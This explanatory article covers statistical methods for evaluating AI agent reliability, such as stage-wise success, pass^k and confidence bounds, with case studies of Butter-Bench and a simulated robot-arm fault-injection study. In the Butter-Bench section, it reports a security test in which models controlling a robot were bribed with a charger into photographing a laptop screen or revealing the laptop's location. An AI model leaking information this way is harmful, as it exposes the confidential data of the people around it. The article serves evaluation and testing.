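# Stage-by-Stage Reliability Evaluation and Adversarial Testing of AI Agents Before Deployment

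## Measuring reliability by stage and testing for failure

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps. A program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund is an agent. So is the software that drives a car, though engineers usually call an agent that steers a machine or another system a controller. Many recent agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

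Before deploying an agent, developers can measure how often it succeeds on the whole task and at each stage, and search for conditions that make it fail. Many do little of either formally. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge, yet 75% of the teams used no formal benchmarks and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the output. Most agents were closely supervised, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person intervened.

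### What a reliability claim contains

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system operates without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. A figure such as "95% reliable" is meaningless without a definition of failure, a period and an environment. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI and accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

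Operating conditions are the range of inputs, tools, users and surroundings that the claim covers. If a refund agent is tested on English requests with a working order database, its success rate may be quite different for requests in Portuguese or when the database times out, so a written test plan lists the conditions before testing starts. Evidence also goes out of date when developers change the model, the prompt or a tool, and Pan, Hong and Xie recommend retesting whatever the change affects.

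Failure needs a careful definition, because two evaluators who define it differently will get different success rates from the same logs. Pan, Hong and Xie count it as a failure when an agent issues the correct refund after opening another customer's file without authorization. They count it as reliable behavior when an agent notices that it lacks the information to decide and hands the case to a person.

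The stated period is a number of hours for a pump, but for an agent it is more often a number of tasks, or miles for a self-driving car. Reliability depends heavily on the length of this period. If failures are independent, an agent with a 1% chance of failing on each task has a 99% chance of getting through one task and a 37% chance of getting through a hundred.

The basic unit of measurement is the run, one attempt by the agent at a task from a fixed starting state. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for language-model agents, defines a task as a written description, a starting state, a set of tools and a pass-or-fail check that compares the final state with the starting one.

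### Success stage by stage

A stage is a part of a task with its own start condition and test of success. The refund agent's stages might be to identify the customer, find the order and pay the right amount. End-to-end success is the share of runs that complete the whole task. Conditional stage success is the share of runs that complete a stage among those that reached it.

Suppose that out of 100 runs the agent identifies the customer in 95, goes on to find the order in 76 of those, and pays correctly in 72 of those. The conditional rates are 95/100, 76/95 and 72/76, or about 95%, 80% and 95%. Multiplied together, the denominators cancel and leave 72/100, which is the end-to-end rate. In general, for stages that an agent must pass in order,

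P(whole task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(last stage, given all the earlier ones).

A stage-wise reliability profile is a table of these rates, one for each stage, with the number of runs and the test conditions. In the example, it points to the order search as the weak stage.

The product of the stage pass rates falls quickly as tasks grow longer. An agent that passes each of 32 stages 99% of the time completes the whole task with probability 0.99^32, about 72%. To complete it 99% of the time, the agent would need to pass each stage about 99.97% of the time.

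End-to-end success alone can also mislead evaluators about which ability an agent lacks. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated network task in which an agent has to find a generated value, carry out a series of other actions, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, usually finished the task once it had seen the value. Many of its failed runs ended before that point, so its end-to-end results made it appear bad at remembering.

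The researchers tested this diagnosis by sending the model a message that explained how to tell the network's services apart, and comparing it with a message of the same length that contained no guidance. With the guidance, the share of runs that reached the value rose from 65.5% to 95.4%. When they repeated the experiment on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the guidance lowered that share, and seeing the value no longer reliably predicted success. A profile measured on one model may therefore be a poor predictor of how its successor behaves.

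### Why rates from isolated stages need not multiply

The product rule is exact when the stage rates come from whole runs, but testers often have too few runs to measure the later stages well. If one run in fifty reaches the last stage, a hundred runs give about two observations of it. A common shortcut is to prepare a state at the beginning of each stage, start the agent there, and multiply the resulting success rates. The product can be too low or too high because the prepared states may differ from the ones the agent reaches on its own.

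One reason is that stages can share a cause of failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-stage example in which a hidden condition, fixed at the start of each attempt at the whole task, determines whether every stage succeeds. If the condition is favorable 90% of the time, each stage tested from a fresh start succeeds 90% of the time, and multiplication gives 81%. The true end-to-end rate is 90%, because the two stages always succeed or fail together. If the 32 stages above shared such a condition, the true rate would be 99%, while multiplication gives 72%. A misread instruction at the start of a run could have this effect, as could a fault in a tool that every stage uses.

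Agents can also recover from errors, or reach the goal by a route that skips a stage. To test how much this matters, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, ran agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten tasks made of dependent stages. They ran each whole task and each stage 100 times, then compared the product of the stage success rates with the real success rate for the whole task. When they counted a run as a success only if the agent gave the correct answer at every stage in order, the product was a good estimate, and the real rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, the product was too low, because agents were reaching the answer in ways that the list of stages left out, and the real rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks. Unrealistic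 starting points are an unlikely explanation, since each stage started from states that the agent had itself reached in earlier successful runs.

Starting states can cause an error in the other direction, because a prepared state is usually tidier than the one an agent leaves behind. The agent may leave a half-edited file, a long and confusing history, or a cup too near the edge of a table. Suppose two stages each succeed 95% of the time from prepared states, but the second succeeds only 80% of the time from the states the agent actually produces. Multiplying the prepared-state rates gives 90%, but the true success rate is 76%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the premise that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment, which testing the stages separately cannot confirm.

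Multiplying the stage success rates can mislead a developer who wants to deploy a useful agent if the result is too high, or one who wants to show that an agent cannot carry out a cyberattack if it is too low. In both cases, even a small set of whole runs is a useful check on the estimate.

### Success on repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

An agent that can do a task may not do it every time. Two measures describe what happens over k runs of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all of them do. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

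pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Pass@k suits work where someone can check the results and keep a good one, such as writing code against a set of tests. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for work where every customer needs a correct answer. When k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

Evaluators calculate pass^k for each task and then average over tasks. Calculating it from the overall average can give a different result. For example, two agents might both average 90%. One succeeds 90% of the time on every task, so its pass^5 is 0.9^5, or 59%. The other always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, so its pass^5 is the average of 100% and 0.8^5 (33%), or 66%. For a given average success rate, uneven performance across tasks raises pass^k and lowers pass@k. The uneven agent may also be easier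 to deploy, since its owner can avoid giving it the tasks it sometimes fails, if the owner knows from testing which they are.

An evaluator must estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. The standard method is to calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. This share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, half of the groups contain the one failure, so the estimate is 50%. Using p^k with the observed success rate of 90% gives 59% instead. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the p^k shortcut is too high on average, while the counting method is right on average. For pass@k, the corresponding estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

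The gap between the measures is large for recent agents. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% right at least once in three attempts and 31% right all three times.

Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, including from 48% to 62% in banking support, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time.

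Both formulas assume that runs are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* warns that real agents' runs often are not. For example, if a tool outage hits a whole batch of runs, they will tend to fail together.

### What a small number of runs can show

If an agent completes ten runs without a failure, its observed failure rate is zero, but an agent that fails one run in ten on average would get the same result about 35% of the time.

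A bound follows from asking how high the true failure rate p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is the rate above which a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this bound is roughly 3/n once n reaches about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

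| Independent runs, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Strictly, 299 clean runs are enough for the 1% bound, according to both Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, so testing by ordinary runs soon becomes impractical for rare and serious failures. Kaur calculates that if the true rate is one in a thousand, a test of 520 prompts will still produce no failures 59% of the time.

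These figures help check rules of thumb. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent take a type of action without supervision after a person has approved it ten times in a row. Ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The approvals are also partly evidence about the reviewer, who was there to stop bad actions and is absent once the agent acts unsupervised. The paper also warns against treating a bound per action as a bound for a whole deployment. At a failure rate of 0.5% per action, a thousand unsupervised actions produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

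When some runs fail, an interval for the success rate is more useful than a one-sided bound. The textbook interval is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1, which are common in agent tests. For nine successes in ten runs, it goes from 71% to 109%. For ten out of ten, it shrinks to a single point at 100%, wrongly implying that no uncertainty remains. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out this second problem in tests of agents that operate computers.

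The Wilson interval avoids this. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out, the derivation begins with the same normal approximation but uses the unknown true rate p in the margin of error, not the observed one. The interval contains every p for which

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n.

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and its solution is

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²).

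The centre of Wilson's interval lies a little closer to 50% than the observed rate does, and the interval always stays between 0 and 100%. Nine successes in ten give an interval of 60% to 98%, and ten in ten give 72% to 100%. With 90 successes in 100, the interval narrows to 83% to 94%. Wilson's method and the textbook formula still differ noticeably at moderate sample sizes. For an observed rate of 88% on 30 cases, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports 76% to nearly 100% by the textbook formula and 72% to 96% by Wilson's.

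All of this counts independent runs, and repeated runs of one task are not new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

(variance of the true success rate between tasks)/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(M × N).

Running the same tasks more times shrinks only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for generalizing to other tasks of the same kind was 7.3 points.

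Similar prompts also make confidence intervals too narrow if the analysis treats the results as independent. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, intervals that accounted for shared prompts and game histories were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored them.

Readers cannot always make such corrections from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. An OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic figure was a count of challenges, each attempted 30 times. A Google figure was also a count of challenges, with each considered solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these numbers can be used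 directly as n in the zero-failure formula, and a result of "0%" reported without a count does not support any bound.

### Ordinary sampling, fault injection and adversarial tests

What testers can conclude from their runs depends on how they choose the test conditions. In ordinary sampling, they draw tasks from the operating conditions in roughly the proportions the agent will meet. They can then estimate a success rate, with an interval around it, but the estimate is only as good as the match between the sample and real use. Kaur gives the extreme case of an agent that fails only on a kind of input that is very rare in the test and very common in deployment. The agent can pass the test and still fail nearly all the time once deployed. A pass in testing followed by failure in deployment is a false clearance, and a larger sample from the same test environment does little to prevent it.

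Fault injection means causing a chosen malfunction, such as a tool timeout or a delayed sensor reading, to see how the agent responds. Testers run the same tasks with and without the fault and measure the drop in performance. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, reports how much of an agent's success remains under a disturbance, along with the share of subgoals it completes. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 normal runs and in 63 of 100 runs with a database timeout, its success rate has fallen by 27 percentage points, give or take about 11 for sampling error. This drop measures the agent's sensitivity to timeouts, but predicting its overall success also requires knowing how often timeouts happen. If they affect 2% of real runs, overall success drops only from 90% to about 89.5%.

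*R-BED* applies a similar comparison to safeguards. Testers run identical tests with the safeguard on and off, then divide the upper bound on the harm rate with the safeguard by the lower bound without it. This gives a deliberately cautious estimate of how much the safeguard helps.

An adversarial test uses conditions chosen to make the agent fail rather than sampled from ordinary use. The tester may be an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes its attack after seeing how the agent responded. One reproducible failure proves that the agent can fail in that way, without the need for a confidence interval. Developers can then fix the fault or restrict what the agent may do. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, but this is harder to interpret because it depends on the attacker's skill and persistence as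 well as on the agent. An agent that fails 90 of 100 adversarial tests may fail very rarely in ordinary use.

For the same reason, a search that finds nothing gives no failure rate. Three hundred failed attacks do not show a failure rate below 1%, as the zero-failure formula would suggest, because the attacks were not a random sample of the conditions the agent will meet. They were also not independent if the attacker learned from each one. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the last, has carried out one trial. For a single trial the formula gives an upper bound of 95%, and that bound applies to how often such a campaign would succeed, not to how often the agent fails at work.

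A search that finds no failures can still be good evidence of safety if the testers know how good the search is. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a system known to have the weakness and seeing how often the procedure finds it. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new agent cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Both results change how confident a developer should be, but neither measures how often the agent will fail. To estimate that, a search has to track how likely each condition it tries is in ordinary use, as some methods for testing driving and walking controllers do.

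## A household robot asked to pass the butter

Butter-Bench tests how well language models can run a small delivery robot. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, published it in October 2025. The main task begins with the request "Pass the butter", and five smaller tests cover skills that a delivery robot might need. Andon Labs scored both the main task and the smaller tests, so its results are a good example of how scores on the parts can differ from the score on the whole. The scores are now out of date, since all the models are from 2025 or earlier.

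### The robot and its tasks

The robot looked like a robot vacuum with a tray on top. It had a camera and a lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser light. It had no arms, so a person had to load and unload the tray. The language model steered the robot by choosing from a list of simple actions, such as driving forward, rotating, going to a coordinate, taking a picture, waiting and docking with the charger. The model could also exchange messages with people on Slack, a workplace chat service.

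Andon Labs deliberately left out low-level motor control. Many robot builders combine an orchestrator, a language model that plans and interacts with people, with an executor, which turns the plan into movements of joints and grippers. If a robot with both drops the butter, it can be hard to tell which one caused the failure. A wheeled robot with ready-made driving commands needs no executor, so its failures mostly reflect the language model's decisions. Andon Labs acknowledged that faults in the surrounding system may have caused some of the failures.

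Each model attempted each task five times, and each run counted as a pass or a fail. For comparison, people steered the robot through the same actions from a computer. The table gives their results and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model with the highest average. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals for five runs.

| Task | What counted as a pass | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Interval for Gemini | Humans |
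|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a delivery | Drives to the exit and takes up a position near the boxes | 100% | 57–100% | 100% |
| Infer which package holds butter | Names the brown paper bag as the likeliest | 40% | 12–77% | 100% |
| Notice absence | Notices that the user is not at the desk, then asks or keeps looking | 0% | 0–43% | 100% |
| Wait for pick-up | Waits until the user has taken the butter, or states that it will | 20% | 4–62% | 67% |
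| Plan a path in several steps | Reaches the kitchen | 40% | 12–77% | 100% |
| End to end: pass the butter | Goes to the kitchen, asks for the butter, takes it to the desk, asks the user to pick it up, and docks | 40% | 12–77% | 100% |
| Average | | 40% | | 95% |

### Why the parts do not multiply to the whole

Multiplying Gemini's five subtask scores gives 1 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. By the product rule, Gemini should never have delivered the butter, but it did in two of five runs.

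The two tests counted different things as a pass, which explains most of the contradiction. The product rule applies to stages that a run must pass in order, and three of the five subtasks are not stages of the delivery. The end-to-end test does not require the robot to find boxes by the exit. The robot also does not have to work out which package contains butter, because it asks for butter in the kitchen and a person puts it on the tray. If the user is at the desk, the robot does not have to notice that someone is missing either. Gemini's zero on noticing a missing user therefore has no bearing on whether it can deliver butter to someone who is there, though it would matter a great deal in a home where people move around.

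The other two subtasks, planning a path and waiting, do have counterparts in the delivery. Their scores multiply to 8%, well below the 40% for the full task. Five runs per task are too few to tell whether Gemini did better in the full task than these two scores imply. An agent with a true success rate of 8% would succeed at least twice in five runs about 5% of the time, which might suggest that the gap is real, but the subtask scores also come from five runs each. If the true subtask rates were at the top of their intervals, 77% and 62%, the product would be 48%.

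In the path-planning test, the user tells the robot it already has the butter and asks it to take the butter to the kitchen. In the full task, the robot goes to the kitchen to fetch the butter. The two journeys may differ in length and difficulty, even though both end in the kitchen.

The waiting test also has a stricter pass condition than the corresponding part of the full task, which helps explain why people passed the full task every time but the waiting test only 67% of the time. In the full task, the robot has to get confirmation in the kitchen before it leaves, but at the desk it only has to ask the user to pick up the butter. An operator who sent that message and drove off at once would fail the waiting test but could still pass the full task as Andon Labs defined it. The waiting test's instruction to deliver the butter and head back to charge may even have encouraged this. Andon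 Labs concluded from the human failures that its procedure for confirming a pick-up was difficult even for people.

Chance may also have played a part. Two successes in three attempts would give a score of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 94%.

The five subtasks are best understood as separate tests of skill. They can show that a model lacks an ability, but not how reliable it is at each stage of a delivery. To measure that, testers would record whether the robot reached the kitchen, received the butter, reached the desk, asked for pick-up and docked in each end-to-end run. The success rates for each stage, counted only among runs that completed the previous stage, would then multiply exactly to the end-to-end rate. Unlike the subtask scores, these records would also show where Gemini's three failed deliveries went wrong.

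### Which comparisons survive

With five runs per task, one more success raises a score by 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, scored 60% on path planning to Gemini's 40%, an apparent lead of three successes to two. If two models both had a true success rate of 50%, their scores on five runs each would still differ about 75% of the time.

Combining the tasks reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Gemini's average of 40% represents 12 successes in 30 runs, with a Wilson interval of 25% to 58%. Its lead over another model would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if that model had four successes or fewer (13% or less), according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of results. The order of models with closer scores could easily change if Andon Labs repeated the test. The small number of runs also weakens Andon Labs' conclusion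 that extra training for robotics does not help, which was based on Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini trained for reasoning about the physical world, doing no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The evidence for a gap between people and models is much stronger. If the human scores came from only three attempts at each task, as the figure of 67% suggests, people succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts, against Gemini's 12 of 30. If people and Gemini were equally good, a gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

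Small samples are common in robotics because each run takes time and someone usually has to reset the scene. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* (2026) calculates that it takes 1,030 runs to narrow the 95% confidence interval around a 90% success rate to about two percentage points on either side, and concludes that most published benchmarks use too few runs to show a significant difference between two systems. It proposes running the tests in simulation, where extra runs are easy to add but the match with a real home is less certain.

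### What the average hid

Gemini's average of 40% includes a perfect score in finding packages and a complete failure to notice when the user was absent. The robot might still be useful for finding deliveries alone. To handle absent users, a developer might need to add a person detector, or a rule that the robot must not leave until someone has confirmed the pick-up.

The records of individual runs also showed different causes behind similar failures. Gemini ER 1.5 failed three of its end-to-end runs because it asked too many clarifying questions, despite instructions to ask only when necessary. xAI's Grok 4 rarely used the wait action and rushed through tasks that depended on a person's reply. In the package test, a Claude model kept rotating the robot to get a better view until it lost track of where it was.

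Some passes were misleading too. Andon Labs examined Claude Opus 4.1's path-planning runs and attributed its 60% score to luck rather than an understanding of the map. A run passed whenever the robot reached the kitchen, even if it had wandered there by accident. Starting the robot from several places would make it less likely that luck is mistaken for skill.

Andon Labs also ran a security test that did not count toward the scores. With the robot's battery running low, a user offered the model a charger in return for a picture of an open laptop's screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a blurry picture, and Andon Labs doubted that the model had recognized the contents as confidential. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused to send a picture but told the user where the laptop was. These exchanges show two ways a robot with a camera can leak information, but not how often such leaks would happen.

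The idea for this test came from a malfunction during early development, when the charging dock failed while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot and the battery was low. After repeated attempts to dock, the model wrote pages of melodramatic text about an "existential crisis". Andon Labs could not reproduce this behavior with newer models. A single accident like this can suggest a fault worth injecting in later tests.

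### One office and one robot

All the runs took place in one office with one type of robot. Andon Labs warned that small changes in lighting or in the position of objects could have affected the results without anyone noticing. Every task also involved delivery, so the results provide little evidence about a robot that cooks, cleans or helps someone out of a chair.

A new building can cause failures that no one thought to test for. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (2026) describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that could handle almost every floor but had trouble on a very high-friction, textured carpet. The company responded by buying a lot of carpets. More runs on the original floors would not have revealed the problem.

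### Newer models

Some language models were handling low-level control, such as the positions of a gripper, within a year of Andon Labs predicting in 2025 that they probably never would. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Understanding Robots, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, although it pauses for seconds at a time to think. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on six tasks with physical robot arms. The models could perform a variety of manipulations, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions. A test like Butter-Bench therefore leaves out much of what can go wrong when a language model controls a robot directly.

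Performance at a higher level of control has also improved quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic staff found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog without human help. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, which connected to the dog's camera and lidar, wrote a program to detect a beach ball and completed the other setup tasks in about 12 minutes on average. It still could not get the dog to push the ball back to its starting point in a controlled way. Ilie and colleagues call the model "quite reliable" at the tasks it can do, but they ran only three trials, and three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 44%.

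In a November 2026 benchmark, models were also better at moving around than at handling objects. The testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot and gave each ten scored attempts at each of ten tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every model got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put a single item of laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

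These results are not directly comparable with the 2025 scores because the humanoid was simulated and each model had five practice runs per task to develop a method and save notes for later. Good navigation in that setting does not show that a model would notice an empty desk in a real office.

The choice of tasks can also decide which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialized robotics models. Understanding Robots found that Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The specialized models had the opposite pattern, so a few more precision tasks could have put one of them in first place.

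The closest recent counterpart to passing the butter is HomeBody, a system from Stanford University and Caltech in which GPT-6 Astra directs a real humanoid robot. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* (2026) describes how the robot explored a kitchen it had never seen, searched its stored images to find a person's pills, took them from a drawer and handed them over. Astra chose from five built-in skills, such as grasping and opening drawers, while a laptop calculated the arm movements. The demonstrations covered two tasks in one laboratory kitchen and show that the system can do this kind of work, but measuring its success rate would require repeated runs with the failures counted.

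Berliner Zeitung also reports success counts from the nonprofit Robocurve. Using two robot arms, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8 of 20. The intervals, 76% to 99% and 22% to 61%, don't overlap, so 20 runs were enough to separate the two models here. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Laurente-Ticong describes another Robocurve experiment, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. After Robocurve added tools that let the model adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in 10 of 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of running the model fell from about $164 to $13 per attempt. If the controls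 made no difference to the success rate, a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time.

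## Injecting faults into a simulated robot arm

When a robot arm drops a block, the cause may be a bad plan or a gripper that would have slipped with any planner. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026), an independent engineer, tried to separate these causes in a simulated task where an arm picks up a red block and puts it down in a marked zone. Joy injected faults at four points of the task and ran every test with two planners, a language model and a conventional program. The program was a matched baseline, a second controller that attempts the same runs as the agent under the same conditions.

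### One run, step by step

At the start of a run, the simulator drops the blocks onto a table and lets them settle for half a second. Alpha, the test software, then passes the position of each block to the planner. The first fault, sensor lag, replaces these positions with older ones.

The planner lists six actions: move above the block, move down to it, grip, lift, move to the zone and release. The language model writes its plan in JSON, a text format for structured data, and a validator checks that no required field is missing. The second fault, output corruption, deletes fields or cuts off the text before this check. If the plan fails the check, the run ends without the arm moving.

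Control software then calculates the joint angles that will bring the gripper to each target. The third fault moves the targets beyond the arm's reach. The fourth weakens or releases the grip as the arm lifts the block. Throughout the run, a safety monitor checks 240 times per simulated second for violent collisions and for blocks leaving the work area.

Joy ran each fault at three intensities, with I set to 0.33, 0.66 and 1. For two of the faults the formulas are

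sensor lag in seconds = 0.10 + 1.40 × I

probability of output corruption = 0.20 + 0.80 × I.

The lowest intensity means a lag of 0.56 seconds or a 46% chance of corruption, and the highest means a lag of 1.5 seconds or a 100% chance of corruption.

### Seventy-five matched pairs

The language model was small and old. Its recorded identifier matches Ollama's *llama3:8b*, a compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in April 2024. Joy had also tried OpenAI's models in a pilot, but all 99 attempts failed before the simulation began, nearly all because of network errors or an exhausted quota.

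The scripted planner calculates its route directly from the true block positions. Its 75 runs are paired one-to-one with the language model's 75, and both runs in a pair use the same random seed (the number that determines the simulator's random choices), starting positions, physics, fault settings and safety monitor.

| Condition | Runs per planner | Scripted planner succeeded | Language model succeeded |
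|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensor lag | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Grip slip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Unreachable targets | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag and slip together | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtotal without corruption | 60 | 33 (55%) | 33 (55%) |
| Output corruption | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 48 (64%) | 33 (44%) |

The totals depend on how many runs Joy gave to each fault. With twice as many corruption runs and the same results for each fault, the scores would have been 70% and 37%. The totals therefore don't reliably show how often either planner would fail in use, where the mix of faults may be different.

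Joy compared the planners with McNemar's test, which uses only discordant pairs, those in which one planner succeeds and the other fails. Alpha produced 15 discordant pairs, all under output corruption and all in favor of the scripted planner. If the planners were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of all 15 favoring the same planner would be 2 × 0.5^15, or about 0.00006.

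Joy reports a p-value of 0.0003, from an approximate version of the test. With b pairs favoring one planner and c favoring the other, it calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 14²/15 = 13.07.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against this version because it misses too many real differences. The choice makes no practical difference here, since every version gives a very small p-value.

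For the 60 pairs without corruption, Joy reports p = 1.00 and concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under the other faults. The test cannot support this conclusion because both planners had the same outcome in every pair. The formula then divides by zero, and p is set to 1 by convention, which Fagerland and colleagues also do. Only 20 of the 60 pairs come from conditions where some runs succeeded and others failed. By the zero-failure formula, 20 pairs without a disagreement are consistent with the planners disagreeing up to 14% of the time.

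### Why corruption stopped only the language model

The scripted planner passes ready-made program objects to the control software instead of writing its plan as text, so the corruption fault had nothing to corrupt. The planner's 15 successes are therefore 15 more runs without a fault, and the experiment's design predetermined the 15-to-0 result. Joy acknowledges that this fault tests the text interface and not the model's reasoning. A matched comparison would require the scripted planner to write its plan in the same format as the model and send it through the same fault and validator.

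The language model's score of 0 out of 15 also conflicts with the stated probabilities. The formula gives a 46% chance of corruption at low intensity, 73% at medium and 100% at high. With five runs at each level, about four plans should have escaped, and the same model succeeded in all ten runs without a fault. The chance that none of the ten low- and medium-intensity plans escaped is

0.464^5 × 0.728^5 ≈ 0.4%.

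The software probably corrupted plans more often than Joy intended. It may have made a separate random draw for each of a plan's six actions, which would have made the chance of all ten plans being corrupted nearly 90%. An earlier version of Alpha had a similar error in the grip-slip fault. It drew a random number at every simulation step, so a slip was certain whatever the setting. Joy fixed this by changing it to one draw per lift.

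A rejected plan also ended the run, with no retry. If corruption affected each attempt independently, allowing one retry would cut the rejection rate at low intensity from 46% to 22%.

Without any injected corruption, one much newer model rarely produced invalid output. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra steer a simulated arm by specifying each position of the gripper. The model succeeded in 737 of 800 runs. Only 3 of its 7,563 answers were unreadable, two of them because it had written part of a number in words. Each of the three caused its run to fail, because the test allowed no retries.

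### What the other three faults tested

Sensor lag did no harm in Alpha, but the fault was mild. The lag was 0.5 seconds at every intensity, although Joy had requested up to 1.5, because the simulation had only half a second of history when the planner queried the block positions. The block dropped 2.5 cm in that time as it settled on the table, which was within the gripper's tolerance of about 3.5 cm. The scripted planner reads true positions, so it may not have received the old data at all.

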